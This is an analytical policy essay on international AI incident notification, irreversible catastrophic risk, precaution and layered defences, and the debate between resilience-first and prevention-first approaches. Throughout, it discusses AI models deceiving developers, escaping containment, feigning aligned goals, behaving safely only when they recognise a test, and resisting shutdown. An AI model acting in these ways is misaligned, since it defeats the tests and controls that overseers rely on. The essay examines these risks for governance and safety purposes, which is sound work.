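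Mengesha, who applies the threshold experiments to AI, writes that cooperation collapses when either the threshold or its consequences are uncertain. The claim about consequences goes beyond what the experiments show. The claim about the threshold fits AI fairly well, because developers have not agreed on the capability level at which disaster becomes likely. Fudenberg and Koh's model of two competing developers assumes that both firms know exactly where the safety threshold lies, so it may overstate how readily real rivals would slow down.

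### The International Health Regulations

Governments have set up notification rules for other risks that cross borders. China was slow to report the outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, in 2002–03, and the international rules of the time covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. In 2005 governments adopted new International Health Regulations, which apply to almost any serious health event and bind nearly every country.

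National authorities have 48 hours to assess an urgent event. They ask whether its impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, they must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours. Some diseases, such as smallpox, always require notification. WHO can also act on reports from other sources and ask a government to verify them. The government then has 24 hours to give a first reply.

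WHO learned of the COVID-19 outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a notice Wuhan health officials had posted online. WHO asked China for information the next day and received a reply on 3 January. Its emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether to declare an international emergency, and WHO declared one on 30 January. If infections double every three days, a nine-day delay multiplies them by eight.

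Earlier notification would have solved only part of the problem. An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 found that WHO could have declared the emergency about a week sooner. It also found that many governments waited through most of February to see what would happen. The regulations could not make governments act on the warning they received.

Prompt reporting may also harm the country that reports. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days dozens of governments restricted travel from southern Africa, against WHO's advice. A government that expects such restrictions has a reason to delay its next report.

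The regulations also require every country to be able to detect and respond to outbreaks, but only about a fifth reported having the necessary capacities by the original 2012 deadline. Amendments in force since September 2025, which the United States rejected, add a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", and a mechanism for financing weaker health systems.

### Nuclear accidents after Chernobyl

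The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark power station in Sweden found radioactive contamination that had not come from their own plant, and the Soviet government acknowledged the accident that evening. The fallout kept some British sheep farms under restrictions until 2012.

Governments adopted two treaties within five months of the Chernobyl accident in 1986. The Convention on Early Notification requires a country to report an accident "forthwith" if radioactive material may cross a border and affect another country's safety. The Convention on Assistance sets out how a country can ask for help, but other countries do not have to provide it. Brazil asked for help under this convention in 1987, after scrap collectors in Goiânia opened a discarded radiotherapy machine.

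| | Health regulations | Nuclear notification |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Two of four conditions, or a listed disease | A release that could matter to another country's safety |
| Deadline | 48 hours to assess, 24 to notify | "Forthwith" |
| Outside check | WHO can use other sources and demand a reply | Other countries' radiation monitors |
| Penalty for silence | None | None |

Countries can disagree about when the nuclear treaty requires notice. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals, where Russia has a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant. Russia denied that the plant was the source, and no country reported a release. The concentrations over Europe were too low to endanger health, so it is not clear that the treaty required a notice.

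In both the Swedish and Urals cases, however, outsiders discovered the release without the responsible country's help. An AI accident may leave no trace that outsiders can detect. If a model deceives its developer or briefly escapes its controls inside a company's network, foreign governments have no instrument that would detect it and depend on the company or its government to tell them.

Mengesha values the health regulations for their fixed deadlines and the International Atomic Energy Agency for its standard scale of incidents, which lets governments interpret a report without first arguing about terms. AI incidents are harder to classify. Psychological harm from chatbots, for example, may build up too gradually for anyone to say when an incident began.

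### How AI capabilities cross borders

People in other countries can download an open-weight model, and a later ban in the developer's country does not apply to their copies. With remote access, the model stays on the developer's servers, so the developer can block a user or shut the model down. But banned users may buy access through a reseller. Countries that rely on remote access to a foreign model can also lose it suddenly if the developer or its government cuts them off.

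One country's restraint gives others limited protection. Suppose a government bans its developers from publishing models that can find software flaws unaided, and a foreign developer publishes a similar model nine months later. The ban has delayed the danger by nine months, which is valuable only if software companies use the time to find and repair flaws.

Resilience at home also has limited effects abroad. A country with good hospitals and vaccine stocks will suffer less from an engineered epidemic, but it cannot stop one from starting in a place where nobody is looking for unusual infections. One capable country can find a software flaw and publish the repair for everyone, but the repair protects only the organisations that install it, and many hospitals and water companies in poorer countries have no one to install it.

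### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gave the first list of signers, with six countries and ten companies. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, now including Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions.

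The developers make the most concrete promise, committing to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The signers also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of safety tests in a standard format. Governments recognise a need for clear legal responsibility when large-scale damage crosses borders.

The Paris Call is much weaker on notification than the health regulations. Its signers "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, but they set no deadline and no level of harm at which a report becomes compulsory. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth, and the text on notification supports that complaint.

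### Proposals at the United Nations

Interest in international rules has grown quickly. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly's main annual meeting in 2026, up from three in 2017. On 23 November, at the end of a summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Reports of near misses are especially useful to other countries, which can learn from them before anyone is harmed.

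UN Secretary-General António Guterres suggested that a framework for managing AI risk start with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods for verifying risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so someone else will have to lead the work.

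Finlay, who co-led the safety discussions at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, makes more specific proposals with the Costa Rican minister Paula Bogantes Zamora. Independent experts would test new systems against agreed capability thresholds before release, and a trust fund would pay for poorer countries to take part in negotiations. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora also want a formal way for the UN's scientific panel to bring its evidence into the next round of talks, because scientists and diplomats currently work separately.

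### Channels for a crisis

The British research institute Chatham House focuses on how governments could prepare for an AI crisis. Officials could draft agreements in advance and leave the hardest questions, such as who pays, until a crisis creates the will to settle them. For example, a US-led draft to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, was ready years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. Governments could also set up emergency back-channels like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, investigate attacks jointly, and agree on "red lines" that would trigger prepared measures.

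Chatham House also proposes cross-border teams of technical experts, based in the existing network of government AI safety institutes. The teams would start with allied countries because those countries already trust one another and share intelligence. That is practical, but the countries with the fewest experts often don't belong to such an alliance.

| Proposal | Triggers | Notification | Help for weaker countries |
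|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | None | Voluntary, no deadline | Easier access to testing methods and results |
| Guterres and the Barbados summit | Still to negotiate | More openness about incidents and near misses | Shared regional computing power, investment in skills |
| Finlay | Capability thresholds before release | Incident reporting after release | Trust fund for taking part in talks |
| Chatham House | Red lines that activate prepared measures | Emergency channels between companies and governments | Response teams, at first among allies |

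None of these proposals yet sets a duty with a deadline, but the health regulations suggest a simple one. A developer would have 24 hours to tell its government if at least two of three conditions held: a model had acted outside the developer's control, the same failure could affect another country, or there was no proven remedy. That government would then alert the others. OpenAI's containment failure in August 2026, when an unreleased model reached external systems, would probably have met the first two conditions. South Africa's experience suggests keeping early reports confidential and protecting those who make them promptly, since developers could otherwise lose more by reporting an incident than by hiding it.

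### Many bodies or one treaty

Supporters of governing through many overlapping bodies argue that each body can start with the countries that are ready and use the expertise it already has. The Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI, as Chatham House suggests, without waiting for a new treaty. If a dispute paralyses one body, the others can continue. Small agreements can also help bring about larger ones. *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations* (Gosnell and Tavoni, 2017) notes that many people read the joint US–Chinese announcement on emissions as an attempt to encourage less willing countries in global climate talks.

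Overlap between authorities can cause problems in an emergency. In Mengesha's example of a cyberattack on a biological laboratory, the laboratory might have to inform health, cybersecurity and police authorities, each with its own form, while the developer reports to someone else. Some officials would receive the same news three times, while others might never receive it. The proposed registry of response plans could reveal such gaps in advance.

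The case for a binding regime rests on incentives. In the experiment with the widest range, most players broke their pledges because each additional expensive chip cost €1 and returned only €0.20 to its buyer. A penalty of more than €0.80 for each missing chip would have made contributing in full worthwhile. Hurlstone and colleagues point to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade in controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. It began with 24 countries and the European Community, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

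A similar agreement on AI could make access to advanced chips or large markets depend on reporting incidents and accepting inspections. But it would probably be harder to enforce, because people can download an open-weight model from another country, whereas only a few companies made most ozone-destroying chemicals and customs officers could stop a shipment. Like national laws on AI, a treaty might also be out of date before it took effect.

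The choice need not be the same for every task. A few capable countries can develop tests, look for software flaws and train response teams without waiting for the rest. Notification is a weakest-link problem, because one government that stays silent can leave all the others unprepared. A short treaty that only requires notification would therefore be worth more than a broad one that few countries join. It would have to include the United States and China, which are home to most of the leading developers and have not signed even the voluntary Paris Call.

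## When recovery is impossible

Warnings, stockpiles and plans that change with the evidence help only if people survive the first failure and have time to respond. Harm is irreversible when a system cannot return to an acceptable state afterwards, with extinction as the extreme case. After such harm, planners cannot move to the next action on an adaptive pathway, and nobody can restore normal service. Wildavsky's case for learning by trial and error also depended on the errors being survivable.

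Harm can be irreversible without killing everyone. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, calls a risk catastrophic if it threatens, for example, several million deaths, and existential if it threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. A society could recover from the deaths of millions and keep its long-term potential, but one that permanently lost control to AI systems might lose that potential without any single disaster. Chin notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes "difficult or impossible to reverse" among the features of systemic risk.

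### Small risks taken repeatedly

If the chance of ruin is q in each year, and the years are independent, the chance of ruin within n years is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With a yearly chance of 1%, this comes to 63% over a century.

| Yearly chance of ruin | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.99% |

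*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) compares ruin to an absorbing barrier, a state that a process can enter but never leave. A gambler who has lost everything cannot place another bet, however good the odds. A person who accepts a small risk of ruin once has no obvious reason to refuse the same risk next year, and a small risk taken often enough becomes a near certainty. The paper therefore concludes that society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

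That conclusion fails if the yearly risk shrinks fast enough. If the risk is 1% a year in the first decade and halves every decade after that, the total risk never rises above about 18%. A society can therefore survive a short period of danger. An 18% chance of ruin is still enormous, but it calls for a different response than a permanent danger does.

### The precautionary principle

The weak form of the precautionary principle appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this form, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This permits early action but lets governments decide how much to do.

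Taleb and colleagues defend a strong form. If an action is suspected of risking severe harm to the whole public, nobody should take it without near-certainty that it is safe, and the people proposing it have to supply the proof. They give several reasons for treating ruin separately from ordinary loss:

- The harm lasts for ever, so its total is in effect infinite, and no finite benefit can outweigh even a small chance of it.
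- Evidence of ruin arrives too late for anyone to use.
- Doubts about a scientific model should make people more cautious, because they widen the range of possible outcomes, including the worst ones.

"The Precautionary Principle" (Taleb et al., 2014) limits the principle to harm that can spread through a whole system and has fat tails. It exempts nuclear power in small amounts, because an accident does most of its damage locally and engineers have studied the risks extensively. It argues that the principle does apply to genetically modified crops, because the plants can spread and crossbreed beyond anyone's control.

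Whether the rule applies to modified crops depends on what counts as a genuine risk of ruin. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops then on sale were more dangerous to human health than conventional ones. Taleb and colleagues would answer that decades without harm prove little about a rare global failure. But the same answer would apply to almost any new crop, drug or machine used worldwide. To decide which suspicions are serious enough to trigger the rule, someone must judge how likely the harm is, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

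The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the main objection to strong precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that every option carries risks, so a rule that forbids risky actions also forbids many of the precautions against them. After the Fukushima accident, for example, Germany sped up the closure of its nuclear power stations. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the closures led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, because coal-fired stations replaced much of the lost electricity.

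Sunstein still supported a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophic risks, one that considers the cost of precautions and the new dangers they create. Taleb and colleagues could accept the German example, since they would not apply their rule to a modest amount of nuclear power. Their position is harder to defend when both choices carry some chance of ruin. If both losses are infinite, multiplying each by its probability gives infinity, so the calculation cannot show which choice is safer. A more useful rule is to choose the lower total chance of ruin, but that again depends on estimating the probabilities.

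### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the path to extinction into three stages, each with its own layer of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps it from becoming global. Resilience, in their narrower use of the word, means that enough people survive a global catastrophe to rebuild. The chance that a danger causes extinction is

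p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, g the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the chance that the global catastrophe kills everyone or prevents a lasting recovery. If c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 1%, the result is 0.02%, or one in 5,000.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide defence against extinction into three layers: prevention, response and resilience. Halving the chance that any one layer fails halves the probability of extinction, so they advise planners to ask which chance they can halve most cheaply. Against a large asteroid, response is a poor investment because the damage is global almost at once, and money for telescopes or emergency food would do more. The cheapest improvements in any layer eventually run out, so a large enough budget should cover all three.

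| Layer | Against an engineered virus | Against an AI system that evades control |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Restrict access to dangerous materials | Do not build it, or contain it |
| Response | Trace contacts and quarantine | Shut it down and isolate networks |
| Resilience | Isolated communities and shelters | The same, if the system does not pursue the survivors |

The last cell is the weak one. A virus reaches an isolated island only if someone carries it there, but an AI system that was trying to kill everyone could work out where people would hide and plan for it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this kind of danger an agency risk. For such a risk, e may be close to 1, and nearly all the protection has to come from the first two layers.

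Mengesha wants far more preparation for AI crises but accepts that prevention still offers the greatest expected benefit against existential risk. The argument for also preparing a response is that even 99% reliable prevention will sometimes fail. If prevention had a 1% chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure in a century would be about 63%, and the chance of extinction would depend on how often the response worked.

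### Failures with a common cause

Layers of defence, like backup generators with a shared design fault, can all fail at once. Suppose three safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.1% of cases. Now suppose that 5% of the time some common cause defeats all of them, and that otherwise they fail independently as before. The chance that all three fail is

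0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³ = 5.1%

This is about 51 times higher, and the usual ways of improving safeguards barely reduce it.

| Change | Chance that every safeguard fails |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Add a fourth safeguard that fails 10% of the time | 5.0% |
| Halve each safeguard's independent failures | 5.0% |
| Halve the frequency of the common cause | 2.6% |

A common cause of failure can come from outside the system. In 1977 a bomb at one airport in the Canary Islands forced aircraft to divert to another, on Tenerife. The parked planes blocked the taxiway, so departing aircraft had to taxi along the runway, and two of them collided in the deadliest accident in aviation history. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the case to show how one emergency can remove the protection against the next, and they also advise against keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer, since the power cut could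 make the plan inaccessible.

There are at least four ways advanced AI could cause several defences to fail together. The simplest is shared equipment. If a laboratory uses an AI model to screen DNA orders, a hospital uses the same model to detect outbreaks and a ministry uses it to coordinate the response, a single flaw could weaken all three defences against an epidemic.

Using different models may help less than it appears to. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions with known answers. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. The exact figures are uncertain because the models may have seen some of the answers in training. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar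 errors. This is worrying because people rely more on AI reviewers as mistakes become harder for humans to spot.

There is some evidence about how to choose a better reviewer. Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, using a file-compression program to measure how much structure the models' answers had in common. They then checked how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated sets of test questions. After a correction for chance, the pairs with the least structure in common agreed on wrong answers about half as much as the pairs with the most, but still more often than chance would predict. An organisation that wants a second opinion should therefore test how differently two models fail, rather than just buy from another company.

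A third common cause is deception by the AI. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) checks seven techniques for making AI systems follow human intentions against seven conditions that might defeat them. The three cheapest techniques, which all adjust a model through feedback after its main training, are vulnerable to the same five conditions. A model that pretends to have its developer's goals could defeat all three. The comparison relies on judgement instead of experiments and leaves out monitoring and other safeguards that do not depend on the model's training.

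Fourth, competition could weaken several layers at once. The two techniques with the fewest weaknesses in Dung and Mai's comparison are also the most expensive, so a company racing its competitors has a reason to avoid them. The same pressure could lead it to shorten its tests and neglect its emergency plans.

### The case for resilience first

Narayanan and Kapoor, the critics of existential risk estimates, wrote *AI as Normal Technology* for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform society as electricity did, over decades and under human control. They also expect companies to give an AI system important jobs only after it has done well in less important ones. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly broke traffic laws to do so, the company would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

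Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero but research could help settle the question. Similarly, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI as an engineering problem, which developers can address by inspecting a model's internal workings, using other AI systems to detect deception, and relying on safeguards outside the model.

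Their objection to drastic restrictions is partly practical. Enriched uranium is hard to obtain, but knowledge of how to build AI is widespread, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A policy that depends on keeping AI in a few hands could fail after one theft or one discovery that makes training cheaper. It would also concentrate power and leave many users dependent on the same few models. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and officials later lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

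The essay also defines the "extraordinary" measures that need special justification. A measure is more extraordinary the more it acts on harm that has not yet happened, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. By this standard, a ban on open-weight models would need strong evidence, much more than voluntary tests before release would. Narayanan and Kapoor think such tests could help by giving defenders more time.

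### The case for prevention or a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the opposite case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train an AI system until it behaves well rather than writing its goals line by line, so its goals may differ from the ones they intended. A system much more capable than people could then pursue those goals at humanity's expense and prevent anyone from stopping it.

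Engineers normally make a new technology safe by studying its failures. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this will not work for superhuman AI, because developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, and the methods then have to work the first time on a system that could. Astronomers can measure an asteroid's path without risking a collision, but the decisive test of a superhuman AI system may be to build it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international agreement to stop development of such systems.

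Gabe and Shimi (2026) put more weight on society's weaknesses. In *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, they argue that destructive uses of a technology are easier to find than constructive ones, and that institutions no longer absorb such shocks reliably. They expect AI to lead to a gradual loss of human power or to extinction. Their argument directly challenges a strategy that depends on better institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the US government is bad at the legislation, funding and coordination that resilience requires, but conclude that it should get better at them.

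The journalist Derek Thompson is between the two camps. In May 2026 he accepted that AI's economic effects had so far resembled those of earlier technologies, but argued that its dangers were unusual enough to justify laws preventing companies from releasing some products.

### Where the two sides part

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems escape human control within a few years. Some measures, such as open release, reduce the danger in one kind of future but increase it in the other. Much of the disagreement is about three factual questions.

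| Question | Resilience first | Prevention first |
|---|---|---|
| How fast will the danger grow? | Over decades, as organisations adopt AI | Possibly within months, once AI improves itself |
| Will there be a warning? | Yes, systems will fail in minor tasks first | Perhaps not, because a capable system could hide its aims |
| Can defenders keep pace? | Usually, since they can use the same tools | Not against something more capable than they are |

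Both sides of the debate about speed can cite evidence from 2026. In May, American unemployment was below 5% and economic growth was about average, which fits slow adoption. But in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) acknowledged "mounting evidence" that AI agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help. By November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, thought that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year if trends continued and nobody slowed down.

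In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the normal-technology framework is correct unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems repeatedly improving themselves. This narrows the dispute considerably, because many people in the other camp expect that discontinuity. Slow adoption is also weak evidence about the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and neither does a system that escapes from a laboratory.

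The record on warnings is also mixed. OpenAI's containment failures in 2026 came to light before they caused a catastrophe, and the company paused some of its work in response, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But people can respond only to failures they detect, and some recent models behave differently when they recognise a test.

Suppose officials give a new model a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a test passes 95% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 2.3%. But if dangerous models can recognise the test and behave safely during it, so that 90% of them pass, the chance falls only to 9.5%, and the officials have learned almost nothing. A series of good results is therefore reassuring only if the tests would have caught a dangerous model that behaves safely when it recognises a test.

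Narayanan and Kapoor support their case for defence with a good historical example. Automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years, yet they came to be used mainly for defence. Britain's cyber security agency added further support in November 2026, when it judged that good practice would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that attackers had the advantage for a while when internet worms first appeared, and that AI could upset the balance again. Hospitals can recover from a bad year of cyberattacks, but if an attack could cause irreversible harm, a short period in which attackers were ahead might be enough for that harm to occur.

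The choice of policy depends most on whether a serious but survivable failure will come before an irrecoverable one. If it does, governments can start with resilience and tighten the rules when it happens. Otherwise, governments that wait for such a failure will act too late, even if AI develops fairly slowly. The incidents of 2026 make early warnings of some kind more likely than not, but they involved systems that people could still stop, so they are much weaker evidence about systems that could resist being stopped.

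### Robust policies when some losses are permanent

Ordinary robustness tests can hide the difference between recoverable and irrecoverable losses. How we judge a policy that works in 98% of simulated futures should depend on whether the other 2% contain a recession or extinction. Averaging regret across all futures treats both as losses that gains in other futures could offset.

One solution is to first reject any policy whose chance of irreversible harm exceeds a ceiling under any plausible set of assumptions, then compare the remaining policies by regret or cost. This avoids the infinities in Taleb and colleagues' argument and is less extreme than maximin. Someone must still choose the ceiling and decide which assumptions are plausible, and because estimates of AI risk vary so widely, every policy might fail the first test. Analysts would then have to look for the policy with the lowest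 chance of irreversible harm.

People who disagree about probabilities may still agree about which steps would be hardest to undo.

| Step | Can someone reverse it? | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a model's weights | No | Copies in many countries |
| Offer the model by remote access | Yes, the developer can withdraw it | Harm already done, stolen copies |
| License frontier developers | Yes, the legislature can repeal the law | Less competition, wider state powers |
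| Halt frontier development | Yes, governments can lift the halt | Secret projects, lost benefits |

Publishing weights should therefore require more evidence of safety than offering the same model by remote access. Narayanan and Kapoor advise being ready to change course, but that would not help once the copies had spread. The decisions in the last two rows are harder to reverse than they look, because officials may be reluctant to give up new powers. A law that expires unless the legislature renews it would reduce that danger.

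Governments could also build the means to stop AI development without yet ordering a halt. They could track large data centres, pass emergency laws, negotiate with other countries and practise shutdowns. Supporters of a halt would object that the order might come too late, and supporters of resilience would object that governments would be tempted to misuse the power. Both objections are reasonable, but a government that does none of this work cannot stop development quickly even if the evidence becomes overwhelming.

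A robust policy also needs layers of protection that fail for different reasons. Dung and Mai recommend prioritizing safety techniques whose weaknesses differ from those of the techniques already in use, even if the new ones are less reliable on their own. They also suggest keeping alternative training methods in reserve, in case AI systems begin to resist being shut down. Companies are unlikely to pay for the most expensive of these methods, so Dung and Mai propose public funding.

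### When delay is cautious and when it is reckless

If a technology could cause irreversible ruin, whether delaying it reduces the total risk depends on what happens in the meantime. Suppose, using invented figures, that dangers unrelated to AI, such as natural and engineered pandemics, carry a 0.1% chance of ruin each year. Advanced AI would halve that chance by improving medicine and surveillance, but building it today would carry a one-time 5% risk of ruin.

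| Choice | One-time risk from AI | Total chance of ruin within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Never build it | None | 9.5% |
| Build it now | 5% | 9.6% |
| Wait 10 years while safety improves | 2% | 7.2% |
| Wait 10 years without improvement | 5% | 10.1% |
| Wait 10 years while a less careful developer takes the lead | 8% | 12.9% |

Waiting is the best choice in the table if researchers use the time well, and the worst if careful developers stop while others continue. A ten-year delay carries less total risk than building now if it cuts the one-time risk from 5% to less than about 4.5%. If AI did nothing to reduce other dangers, building it now would raise the total risk to 14%, and never building it would be the safest choice.

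People who argue that delay is reckless usually rely on the last row. *AI is not normal technology* rejects the view that AI is merely a new tool, yet opposes slowing defensive work while adversaries improve their means of attack. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a system nobody can control is no safer when a friendly country has it, so they want a halt in every country. On either argument, a halt would lose much of its value if only some countries observed it.

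Governments could restrict the training of more capable models while giving hospitals, software companies and vaccine researchers early access to existing ones. Defenders would then benefit from the restriction even if it lasted only a few months.
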